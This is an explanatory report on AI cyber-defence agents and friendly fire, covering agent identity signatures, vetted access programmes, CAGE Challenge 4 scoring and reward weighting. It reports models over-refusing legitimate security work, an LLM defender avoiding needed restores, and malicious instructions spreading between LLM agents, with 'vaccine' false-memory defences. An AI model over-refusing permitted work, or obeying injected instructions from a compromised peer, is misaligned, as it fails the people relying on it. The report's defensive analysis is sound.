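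All of these choices assume that the identifier is right. A bank might use one identifier for every desk, even though one desk is selling for a pension fund and another is buying for an unrelated client. The exchange would block a genuine trade between different owners. It could not detect the mistake from the orders, because they would look just like orders from two algorithms trading for the same owner. Cryptographic proof of who sent them would not help either, because both came from the bank.

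The opposite mistake is to give one owner's algorithms different identifiers. The exchange then treats them as unrelated and lets them trade with each other. A bank therefore has to assign identifiers according to whose money is at stake and who makes the decisions, not simply which company sends the order. It also has to update them when an algorithm moves to another desk or starts trading for a new client.

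If an employee enters the wrong identifier, the blocked trade is a slip, like the mistyped firewall rule. If the bank deliberately uses one identifier everywhere to prevent wash trades, without realising that this will also block its clients' legitimate trades, the blocked trades are friendly fire. If the bank knows this and still prefers losing a few trades to risking a manipulation charge, the lost trades are accepted harm, although the clients may never learn why their orders disappeared.

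## Proving identity to another system

A stock exchange can tell which bank sent an order, but many other defenders cannot reliably identify who they are dealing with, because an attacker can forge an address and anyone can claim to be authorised. Air forces had a similar problem in the Second World War and solved it with a radio signal that only friendly forces could answer. Computers now verify each other's identity in much the same way, but they must still decide whether to grant access.

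### Identification friend or foe

Early radar screens showed every aircraft as a featureless blip. In September 1939, British fighters shot down two British planes in the Battle of Barking Creek. Britain and Germany both fitted aircraft with transponders, radios that reply automatically to a particular signal. This system is called identification friend or foe, or IFF.

One German aircraft identification set used a code that changed daily. The radar operator on the ground signaled the set by changing the rate of the radar's pulses. The set replied with the day's code, which made the blip lengthen and shorten in a matching pattern. But it replied to anybody who sent the right pulses. British engineers built a transmitter that triggered the German sets, and British fighters followed the replies to the aircraft. Later military systems check that a signal comes from a friend before replying.

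A daily code is also open to a replay attack, in which an enemy records a genuine reply and sends it again later. The usual remedy is to issue a fresh challenge each time, so that an old recording no longer works. The questioner sends a number it has never used before, and the friend combines it with a secret key and returns the result. The questioner then checks the result by doing the same calculation.

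A relay attack gets around this. The attacker passes the fresh challenge to a real friend somewhere else and passes back the friend's answer, which is correct because a friend produced it. The questioner can time the reply, since relaying adds a delay. Or the friend can include in its signed answer the name of the party it believes it is answering, so that the answer is useless to anyone else.

Even a perfect system of this kind can only identify friends. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder, or a light civilian plane that never had one.

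A missing identity is stronger evidence of an attack when most harmless sessions have one. The company in the earlier example had 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so 9% were real. Suppose that some harmless sessions carry an identity the company trusts, that attackers have none, and that identified sessions cause false alarms as often as other harmless sessions. If 1% of harmless sessions are identified, an alarm about an unidentified session is still only 9% likely to be real. If 90% are identified, the figure is 50%, and at 99% it is 91%. At that point the company could reasonably isolate unidentified machines on a single alarm. The few harmless machines that cannot identify themselves, perhaps because they are old, would then be treated much more harshly than before.

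A failed identity check doesn't prove hostility. It can justify ignoring a message, but it doesn't justify overwriting the apparent sender's software, which is what Blue-17 did in the NATO group's story.

### How an AI agent signs a web request

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their IP address or their user agent, a name the program gives itself. But many programs may share an address, and any program can copy a name. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard way to sign parts of a web request. An IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is adapting it for bots and AI agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, 2026) sets out the group's main proposal.

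Suppose a travel agency runs an AI agent that looks for rooms on a hotel's website.

1. The agency creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a directory at a fixed location on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent signs at least the name of the hotel's site and the web address that leads to the agency's directory. It also signs the current time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a label for this kind of signature.
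3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the agency's web address.
4. The hotel's server fetches the directory, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint.
5. The server uses that key to check the signature against the request it received. It also checks that the signature has not expired.

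The hotel can then set a rule for the agency, such as a limit on requests per minute, and apply it wherever the agent connects from. If the agency shares a cloud provider's addresses with a spammer, the hotel can block the spammer and still admit the agency.

Anyone who copies the signature can replay it until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. The signature will not work on another hotel's site because it covers the first hotel's name. But the minimum signature does not cover the page or the action, so the copier could use it to request any page on the first hotel's site or to submit a booking. The agent can prevent this by also signing those details and a digest (a short fingerprint) of any data it submits. The hotel can also require a number that works only once, but it must then keep a record of the numbers already used. If the expiry time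 is very short, a friendly agent whose clock is wrong may fail the check.

Other harmless faults can make a friendly agent fail the identity check. A server between the agent and the hotel may rewrite something the agent signed and invalidate the signature, much as mailing lists broke email signatures by adding footers. The agency's own bot protection might stop the hotel's server from fetching the keys, so Meunier and Major advise operators to exempt the key directory from that protection.

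They also distinguish an invalid signature from an unverified one, which the server could not get the information to check. If the agency's directory is down, a server must not discard the keys it has already saved. Otherwise a fault at one website would make all of that agency's agents unrecognisable to every site at once. This is a sensible precaution against friendly fire, though a stolen key may also keep working during the outage.

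In late 2026 the proposal was still a draft. According to Nati Elimelech's blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group was supposed to submit its standards for approval by the end of April, but its first version of this document dates from September and expires in March 2027. Cloudflare already verifies these signatures, and programmers can use several public implementations. It is unclear how much agent traffic carries them, but Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests overall are unsigned.

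### What a signature leaves open

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm whose AI agent starts scanning one of the hospital's servers. The software protecting the server needs to answer four questions.

| Question | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | A signature linked to the firm's web address | Whether the hospital hired the firm |
| For whom is it acting? | A statement signed by the hospital that names the firm | Which systems the firm may test |
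| What may it do? | A list of permitted systems, actions and times | Whether the agent keeps to the list |
| Is it behaving? | Records of what it has done so far | What it will do next |

Web Bot Auth helps establish only who runs the agent, and it does so incompletely. Meunier and Major explain that a valid signature proves that the message's signer holds a key published at a certain web address. It does not prove who the signer is, or that the agent is harmless or has permission. A criminal could register a web address that looks like the security firm's and sign every request correctly.

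A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card listing an agent's identity, purpose and keys. Websites could then find out an agent's stated purpose more easily, but the operator writes the card and could lie on it.

To show whom it acts for and what it may do, an agent needs delegation, in which one party passes some of its authority to another. The hospital could sign a permission that lets the holder of the firm's key scan 40 named servers from Monday to Friday without changing any data. The firm's agent could then give a helper program a narrower permission to scan ten of them. A server would check the whole chain of permissions, starting with the hospital's signature, and allow only what all of them allowed. If the helper tried to scan an eleventh server, the defender could refuse that one request without blocking the firm.

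Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to later specifications, but it allows a request to carry two signatures, for example one from a person's agent and one from a remote browser the agent uses. The browser's signature can show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised it to do so. For software inside and between companies' cloud systems, a separate IETF draft announced by Sheffer (2026) combines signed requests with an identity token for each program. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents.

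The hospital may also want to end the test early, so it needs a way to revoke a permission before it expires. It can publish a list of revoked permissions for every server to check, or it can issue permissions that last ten minutes and keep renewing them. With ten-minute permissions, a revoked agent has to stop within ten minutes, but so does every legitimate agent if the renewal service fails. A defender that treats expired permissions as attacks would then cause friendly fire. The defender would do less harm by refusing new actions and checking with the hospital.

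Web Bot Auth has no mechanism for revoking keys. An operator whose key is stolen can remove it from the directory, but other servers may keep using their saved copies, for up to a day in the draft's example. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes help when a thief has copied some signatures, but they don't stop a thief who has the key and can sign new requests.

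### Stolen identities and honest newcomers

An attacker with stolen credentials can pass identity checks. In July 2026, for example, intruders at Hugging Face collected credentials and spread to several of its internal systems. A defender should therefore keep watching an agent it has identified as a friend and judge its behaviour separately. If the hospital's tester suddenly copies patient records, the defender should not let it continue just because its signature is valid. Giving each agent its own key also limits the damage a stolen key can do.

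The opposite failure affects honest newcomers. An agent that signs its first request has a valid identity but no history, like the new bakery whose emails nobody had reason to trust. A banned agent can also publish new keys at a new web address and return as a newcomer, which Meunier and Major do not try to prevent. Bans therefore have little effect if websites treat newcomers generously, but treating them harshly penalizes honest newcomers for other agents' misconduct. As a compromise, a website can let a new agent read a few pages a minute and raise the limit as it builds a record. This works for a shop's catalogue, but not for a security tester who needs broad access on the first day.

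An established operator can vouch for a newcomer, but this gives established operators power over who gets in. Because so many websites use Cloudflare, its view of an agent can matter much more than any one site's. This helps small sites, which have no time to investigate every bot, but if Cloudflare misjudges an agent, the mistake affects many sites at once.

### Perplexity's disputes with Cloudflare and Amazon

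In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to read websites that had refused it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of an outside browser service. It also argued that a program fetching a page at a user's request is different from a crawler collecting pages in bulk.

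If Perplexity had signed the disputed requests, the signatures would have shown that it sent them. But a policy of signing its official traffic would not have cleared it, because unsigned requests could still have come from anyone, including Perplexity.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about permission. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users through their Amazon accounts. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

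In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had given theirs (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). On appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals to its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon called the assistant "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

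The appeal court lifted the order on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court held that Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's computers through the assistant, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim under the federal law. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* adds that the judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for AI agents. The ruling did not decide the lawsuit.

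Both sides have a reasonable case. A customer may want help with shopping, and a shop that can identify every assistant can also exclude its rivals' assistants. But Amazon has to protect its customers' accounts, which is harder when an assistant hides what it is. If Amazon blocks the assistant, that is not friendly fire, because Amazon has correctly identified the program and chosen to block it. Friendly fire becomes a risk if welcome agents also pose as human shoppers because they fear a block, since software that looks for disguised bots will block them too. Agents have little reason to sign their requests unless websites treat signed requests better than unsigned ones.

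### Vetted access to AI models for security work

AI companies use identity checks to decide who may bypass some of their misuse filters. With this vetted access, they check users in advance instead of relying on a typed claim of authorisation.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and advanced research and is open only to organisations. OpenAI considers who the applicants are, what they plan to do and how much they could help security in general. Since September 2026, individuals have also needed a hardware security key to log in, so nobody can get into their accounts with a stolen password alone.

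In August 2026 OpenAI published the share of requests about advanced attack methods that its models completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes them. The model had learned to refuse such requests, so removing the filters barely changed the rate. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained that it kept refusing requests.

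The questions were not about logs or firewalls, so the 2.0% does not mean that Blue is useless to defenders. The 95.0% measures the newer model's willingness to answer, not its ability to recognise a legitimate user. Someone who stole an approved account would presumably get the same answers, so OpenAI depends on vetting, account security and monitoring to keep attackers out.

Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which announced three tiers of vetted access in October. Its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the conditions.

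| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and the tools for them | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part in the review |

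Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some work that a tier allows.

Even two days is too long for a company that applies after a break-in, when responders may need answers within hours. Approval may also not take effect until an administrator assigns it to the right people, and OpenAI's users may have to switch it on for each request. Organisations should apply before they need access, then try the model on an old incident to make sure it works. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recommends monitoring how often models refuse, which would also show when an update has made an approved model less useful.

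Newcomers face the same difficulty as on the web. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. An applicant that proves its identity can therefore still be refused because of what might happen to the access later.

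Delegation is restricted too. A consultant approved by Anthropic needs separate approval to work for clients, and Daybreak does not cover services for outside customers, who must go through a partner programme. A hospital without a security team therefore cannot automatically use a vetted consultant's access.

Users report different experiences. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across leading models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) found that high costs and changing restrictions made consistent use of the best models almost impossible for smaller companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to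 have published how many legitimate applicants it rejects, so it is hard to know which experience is typical.

Vetting also reduces privacy. In autumn 2026 OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Security researchers feared that their work would train a competitor. OpenAI later said that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). A provider cannot detect misuse without looking at what people do, but defenders who handle a client's secrets may prefer to run a weaker model on their own machines.

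Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Governments can also decide who gets access. In June the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let the company restore it for a limited group of government-approved organisations.

Providers can rely less on vetting if they restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when a product returns only a finished patch or an alert and nobody can instruct the model directly. A hospital could benefit from such a product without qualifying for vetted access. The product would help less in an unusual break-in, when responders need to ask questions its designers did not expect.

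### Advance notice of planned tests

Security teams can avoid many mistakes by telling each other about a test before it starts. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. But an automated defender can still isolate the tester's machine if the approval is only in a manager's inbox.

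Suppose a network receives 100 scans in a week, 90 from its own testers and 10 from attackers. If the testers give no notice, an alarm about a scan has a 10% chance of being caused by an attacker. If they announce 81 of their scans in a form the defender can check, only 9 harmless scans remain unexplained, and the chance for an alarm about an unexplained scan rises to 53%. Notice therefore helps the defender find attackers as well as avoid acting against testers.

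A useful notice gives the addresses or keys the testers will use, the systems they may touch, the start and end times, and the phone number of someone who can stop the test. It should also expire automatically, since an attacker could use a forgotten exemption. During the test, the defender can keep recording alarms, allow only the announced actions, and call the contact before it isolates anything. It should not ignore everything from the testers' address, because an attacker who learns of the test could forge the address or break into a tester's machine.

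Some tests check whether the defenders notice an intrusion, and telling them about the test would spoil the result. The organisation can instead inform only a small group that takes no part in the defence. When the defenders find something suspicious, they ask this group whether it belongs to the test. Automated defenders are harder to handle. If the organisation gives the software details of the test, the test no longer measures how it would respond to a real intruder. Without those details, the software may cut the test short, as Microsoft's did to Prinos and Brush. The organisation could let the software act normally on spare machines and, on machines that patients or customers depend on, only record the action it would have taken.

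Notice also has to reach everyone whose defences the test will cross. If the hospital's website runs on a hosting firm's servers, the hosting firm may block the testers or suspend the hospital's account, even though the hospital approved the test. Somebody also has to read the notice, and a registry of sinkholed domains did not protect researchers from the Citadel seizure.

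## Training agents to recognise and spare legitimate counterparts

Many legitimate programs carry no signature, and nobody announces them in advance, so a defender has to judge them by their behaviour. Researchers try to teach this through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties for the results, and learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. The evidence comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because an agent cannot learn by trial and error on a working network during a real attack. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, write that they know of no defender in real use that learned its responses this way.

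### Inferring what a counterpart is

Suppose an unfamiliar program starts working on a company's network. The company's defender estimates from past experience that such a program has a 90% chance of being a friend. The program then reads an unusually large number of files, which an attacker is four times as likely to do as a friend. A minute later it connects to a server abroad, which an attacker is also four times as likely to do.

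The odds that the program is a friend start at 9 to 1. Each action multiplies the attacker's side by four, so the odds become 9 to 4 and then 9 to 16. The probability of a friend therefore falls from 90% to 69% after one action and to 36% after two. In general:

odds of a friend after an action = odds before it × (probability that a friend would do this) / (probability that an attacker would do this)

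The defender again uses Bayes' theorem, but applies it after every action instead of once per alarm. In the earlier example, the best response was to throttle when the chance of an attack was between 4% and 36%, and to isolate above that. Here the chance of an attack is 31% after the first action, so the defender should throttle the program, and 64% after the second, so it should isolate it. If a valid signature had raised the starting probability of a friend to 99%, the chance of an attack after the same two actions would have been only 14%, and throttling would have been enough.

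Rare behaviour can be legitimate. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues trained agents to protect a simulated convoy of military vehicles. They point out that an emergency-brake signal is always unusual but not always malicious. If friends and attackers send such signals equally often, another signal should not change the odds that its sender is an attacker.

A defender can also easily count the same evidence twice. A backup program that reads many files will usually send them somewhere, so the foreign connection is less surprising once the defender has seen the reading. If, among programs that have read many files, attackers are only 1.2 times as likely as friends to make the connection, the probability that the program is a friend falls to 65%, not 36%, and the defender should keep throttling it.

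### When the counterpart may be pretending

These calculations assume that attackers behave as they did in the past. An attacker who knows what the defender looks for can imitate a friend. Suppose a friend is 1.1 times as likely as an attacker to perform each routine action, such as checking for updates, because most attackers don't bother. An attacker who performs 50 of these actions raises the defender's odds that it is a friend from 9 to 1 to more than 1,000 to 1. After the two suspicious actions, the defender would still put the probability that it is a friend above 98%.

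One remedy is to cap how far routine behaviour can raise the estimated probability that a program is a friend. With a cap of 95%, the two suspicious actions would lower the probability to 54%, low enough for the defender to isolate the program. But years of good behaviour would then protect a friend no better than a few days of it.

A better way to tell attackers from friends is to look for actions that attackers need to take and friends do not. Decoys, which are fake services that ordinary users have no reason to contact, can help detect such actions. An attacker searching for a way in has trouble avoiding every decoy, and contact with one is strong evidence of an attack even if the visitor had behaved well until then. Hired testers will also touch decoys, so the defender still needs notice of planned tests.

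Imitating a legitimate program can also slow an attacker down. An attacker who copies files no faster than a backup program would may need weeks to steal a large database, which gives the defender more time to find other evidence.

### Partners an agent has never met

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with partners without having trained or agreed a plan with them. In a common approach, an agent keeps models of several kinds of partner, updates the probability of each as it watches, and chooses an action that suits the most likely kinds. For example, a defender that recognises a repair tool could leave a machine alone until the tool has finished repairing it.

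Research on ad hoc teamwork normally assumes that all partners want the team to succeed, so a wrong guess about a partner makes the team less efficient. A defender cannot assume that its partners share its goal, because an apparent partner may be an attacker. It therefore needs a model of attackers who pose as partners.

Agents often train only with copies of themselves, because copies are easy to make and always available. The copies develop shared habits, which the agent learns to treat as normal behaviour for a friend. Suppose that a defender's copies send data in large batches only 0.1% of the time, while attackers do so 40% of the time. The defender learns that attackers are 400 times as likely as friends to send a large batch. But if 20% of other companies' legitimate programs send large batches, attackers are only twice as likely as those programs to do so. A defender that was 90%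 sure a stranger was a friend would lower that to 2% after seeing a large batch, when it should lower it only to 82%.

Designers can help a defender learn to recognise and spare legitimate programs by training it alongside varied partners, including programs from different suppliers, older versions, slow or faulty programs, and programs with different jobs. Ten partners from the same training process may add little variety if they all learn the same habits. Too much variety is also a risk, because a defender that learns to accept almost any behaviour from a friend will have little basis for identifying an attacker.

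Researchers training simulated defenders have mostly varied the attackers and the networks rather than the friendly agents. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the winner of the first CAGE Challenge, a 2021 competition for simulated defenders, trained one set of responses for each of two scripted attackers and a separate program to choose between them. Cheah and colleagues varied where and when their scripted attacker struck. They decided against an attacker that learns, partly because it and the defender might become very good at beating each other and worse at everything else.

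Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, trained separate parts of a defender to investigate machines and to repair them. They could reuse the repair part against new attackers, but had to retrain the investigating part briefly because each attacker caused a different pattern of alerts. This suggests that recognition is the part of a defender most likely to fail with unfamiliar agents, though the only unfamiliar agents tested were attackers.

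### How CAGE Challenge 4 works

The fourth CAGE Challenge, released in 2024, includes benign agents that defenders can disrupt. The rules are in *CAGE Challenge 4* by TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The simulated network belongs to a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Five defending agents guard seven zones with 4 to 16 machines each. Four agents guard one zone each, and the fifth guards the three headquarters zones.

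The attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network and tries to spread from there. Benign agents represent ordinary users and choose at random between working on their own machine and contacting a service elsewhere. Occasionally one falls for a phishing email and lets the attacker in, so a harmless user and an attacker can share a machine.

A defender receives alerts about suspicious processes and connections in its own zone, but it cannot see which machines are compromised. It also receives the current mission phase, the rules on which zones may communicate, and an eight-bit message from each of the other defenders. Each action by a benign agent has a 1% chance of causing a false alert. The attacker's quick scan has a 75% chance of causing an alert, and its slower scan has a 25% chance. If one action in a hundred were a slow scan and the rest were harmless, only about 20% of the alerts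 would be real.

Examining a machine or setting up a decoy takes a defender two steps of the simulation, and removing suspicious processes takes three. Restoring a machine to a known good state takes five, and its user cannot work in the meantime. Blocking traffic between zones takes one step but cuts off legitimate users until the defender allows the traffic again.

The defenders share a score that starts at zero and only falls. The penalties depend on the zone and the phase of the mission. These are the figures for one of the two operational zones:

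| Event in Operational Zone A | First phase | During the zone's own mission |
|---|---|---|
| A benign agent cannot work on its machine | −1 | −10 |
| A benign agent cannot reach a service | −1 | 0 |
| The attacker disrupts a critical service, or a benign agent uses a compromised one | −1 | −10 |

During the mission, the defenders lose as many points for stopping one user from working as for letting an attack succeed. If a user tried to work during all five steps of a restore, they could lose 50 points, so they have a strong reason to avoid unnecessary restores.

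But the penalty is the same whether the attacker or a defender stopped the user from working, so the total does not measure friendly fire. The challenge also tests only part of the problem of recognising friends. Defenders have to work out whether a machine is compromised, but they never meet an unfamiliar program with a legitimate but unusual job, because all the benign agents follow the same random script.

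### Scores and repairs to clean machines

Rice and colleagues report an average score of about −6,593 with no defence. The competition's winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. KEEP, a learning system that represents the network as a graph of connected machines, came fifth with −193.68. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes it as the best entry that did not rely on human-written rules of thumb. After the competition, Singh and colleagues reached −129.53 with H-MARL Expert, which combines learning with a simple human rule to repair a machine if there are signs of compromise and otherwise investigate.

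Small differences between these scores mean little. Rice and colleagues found that an average over 100 runs of KEEP has a standard error of about 6 points, more than the gap between the competition's top two. After repairing some faults in KEEP's training program, they also retrained it from three random starting points and got scores from −317 to −190, so a good published score does not guarantee that the same method will produce a good defender when retrained.

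None of these scores measures how often a defender disrupted benign agents. The closest available figure is the share of repairs that defenders carried out on clean machines, which Singh and colleagues reported for their own systems.

| Defender | Average score | Repairs on clean machines |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −130 | 27% |
| H-MARL Meta, which learns when to investigate and when to repair | −182 | 39% |
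| MARL Decentralized, which learns everything as one task | −180 | 73% |

H-MARL Meta and MARL Decentralized scored almost the same, but MARL Decentralized wasted nearly twice as large a share of its repairs. An operator comparing only their scores would miss this difference.

Rice and colleagues measured KEEP in a similar way. In each run of 500 steps, it restored machines about 77 times, but only 45.6% of those machines were compromised just before the restore finished, so it restored a clean machine about 42 times per run. It also removed processes on machines about 103 times per run. Only 24% of those machines were compromised, not much better than the 19% expected if it had chosen among its machines at random.

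These figures are only a rough guide to the harm to users. Restoring a clean machine harms nobody if its user is idle, but the figures leave out the harm from blocked traffic.

The score can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. Rice and colleagues discovered that the simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order because the defender is still busy with something else. The published penalty tables don't list this deduction. The researchers added a rule to KEEP that used the simulator's hidden records to order restores only for compromised machines. KEEP with this rule scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone when the rule gave orders to busy defenders, but about the same when it waited until they were free. Both versions carried out exactly the same actions on the network, so the whole difference between them came from deductions for discarded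 orders.

The simulations give some support to the idea that hiding slows an attacker down. H-MARL Expert lost about 100 points to an attacker that always used the slow scan, and 130 to the standard attacker, which mixes slow and quick scans. Singh and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the time the attacker spent scanning. But a real attacker could wait much longer than the simulation's 500 steps.

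### Defenders built on language models

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used language models to control the defenders in CAGE Challenge 4. A team made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini agents averaged a score of −2,547 against several kinds of attacker, while a team of retrained KEEP agents averaged −493. The language models were also about 100 times slower. Each setting had only two runs, and GPT-4o-mini was small even for its time, so the gap is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

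In a mixed team with four KEEP agents, a defender run by the language model o3-mini examined machines and set up decoys but avoided restoring any. Castro and colleagues suspect this was because their instructions included a warning that restoring a machine disrupts its user. The instructions did not mention the scoring system, so the model could not work out how much disruption was worth accepting. The GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than no defenders at all against an attacker that concentrated on critical services.

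Castro and colleagues did not count how many benign agents their defenders disrupted. A defender that never restores machines avoids one kind of friendly fire, but its users may still be unable to work because the attacker has disrupted their services.

### Choosing a penalty for harm to friends

A designer can state the balance explicitly by training an agent to maximise:

R − λH

R is the reward for stopping attacks, H is the harm the defender does to friends and neutrals, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. In the earlier example, isolating an attacker prevented 20 units of harm and isolating a friend caused 5. If p is the probability of an attack, an agent trained with weight λ should isolate when p × 20 is greater than λ × (1 − p) × 5, which happens when p is above λ/(λ + 4).

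| Weight λ | Isolate when the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 96% |

Each of the company's alarms had a 9% chance of being real. A weight of 0.1 would train the agent to isolate every session its detector flagged, including about 1,000 harmless ones a day. A weight of 100 would train it not to isolate even sessions that a second, independent check had also flagged, although these were 90% likely to be attacks.

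If the penalty for hitting friends has a high weight from the start of training, an agent may learn to do nothing before it has learned to tell friends from attackers, because a new agent acts almost at random and hits many friends. One answer is to start with a low weight and raise it gradually.

Designers also have to retrain the agent whenever they want a different balance. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining two sets of preferences after training. One comes from an ordinary trained defender, and the other favours actions that protect the operator's priorities. A setting, α, between 0 and 1, determines how much each set counts.

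Suppose the trained defender has an 80% chance of restoring a server and a 20% chance of only removing suspicious processes. If the operator's priorities favour removal by 90% to 10%, setting α to 0.5 gives a 45% chance of a restore and a 55% chance of a removal. The operator can change α during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues tested this approach in simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines and found that it kept working as the networks grew, while changing the reward during training failed on the larger ones.

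However, their measure of success only partly reflects friendly fire. The defender earns credit for preventing or repairing an attacker's damage to important servers, so restoring a compromised server counts towards availability even though the restore makes the server unavailable for a while. To train an agent to spare legitimate counterparts, a designer has to record the harm the defender causes separately from the harm the attacker causes.

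### A fixed limit on harm

Instead of choosing a weight for H, designers can set a limit on its average, and the agent maximises R within that limit. During training, software can enforce the limit by raising λ when average H is above it and lowering λ when average H is below it. ClueBot NG's operators use a simple version of this method when they cap the share of good Wikipedia edits that the bot may revert.

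A limit on mistaken isolations is easier for an operator to understand than a weight. If the company allowed ten a day, its agent could isolate sessions that both the detector and the second check had flagged. This would stop about 89 of the 100 attacks and isolate about ten harmless sessions.

But a limit does not adjust to the size of the threat. Suppose that malicious sessions rise from 100 to 10,000 a day. Under the limit, the agent would still isolate only the sessions that both checks flagged, about 8,900 attacks and ten friends. An agent with a weight of 1 would isolate everything the detector flagged, stopping about 990 more attacks and hitting about 980 more friends. At 20 units for each attack and 5 for each friend, the extra isolations would prevent about 19,800 units of harm and cause about 4,900.

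If the designer has overestimated the harm that attacks do, giving harm to friendly agents a weight in the agent's decisions is riskier than setting a limit on it. With a weight, the agent will sacrifice any number of friendly agents as long as the calculation favours it, while a limit caps how many it can harm. A sensible compromise is to use a weight for ordinary decisions and add a limit that only a person can raise.

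A limit on the average allows an agent to isolate no legitimate counterparts for nine days and 100 on the tenth, so operators also need a cap on actions in any one hour. An agent that stays within its limit in a simulator may exceed it on a real network, where legitimate counterparts behave in ways that did not occur in training.

### The security tax on cooperating agents

Agents that work in teams have to decide which of each other's messages to act on. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues studied this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) by simulating teams of language-model agents working towards a shared goal. They had an attacker take over one member, whose malicious instructions could then spread from agent to agent.

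Researchers tested two defences against the spread of malicious instructions between agents. One gave the agents general instructions to be careful about unsafe requests. The other, called a vaccine, gave an agent false memories of having already received a malicious message and handled it safely. Both reduced the spread, but they also tended to make the agents less willing to cooperate with harmless requests, a loss known as the "security tax". *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term more broadly for the efficiency a team loses to monitoring and controls.

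Whether a defence is worth the harmless requests it blocks depends partly on how common malicious requests are. Suppose that a team of agents handles 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. A new defence raises the share of malicious requests that the agents refuse from 60% to 90%, but also makes them refuse 5% of harmless requests. For every extra malicious request it stops, it blocks about 167 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if the malicious request would have deleted a company's records, but not if it would have wasted a few minutes of computing time.

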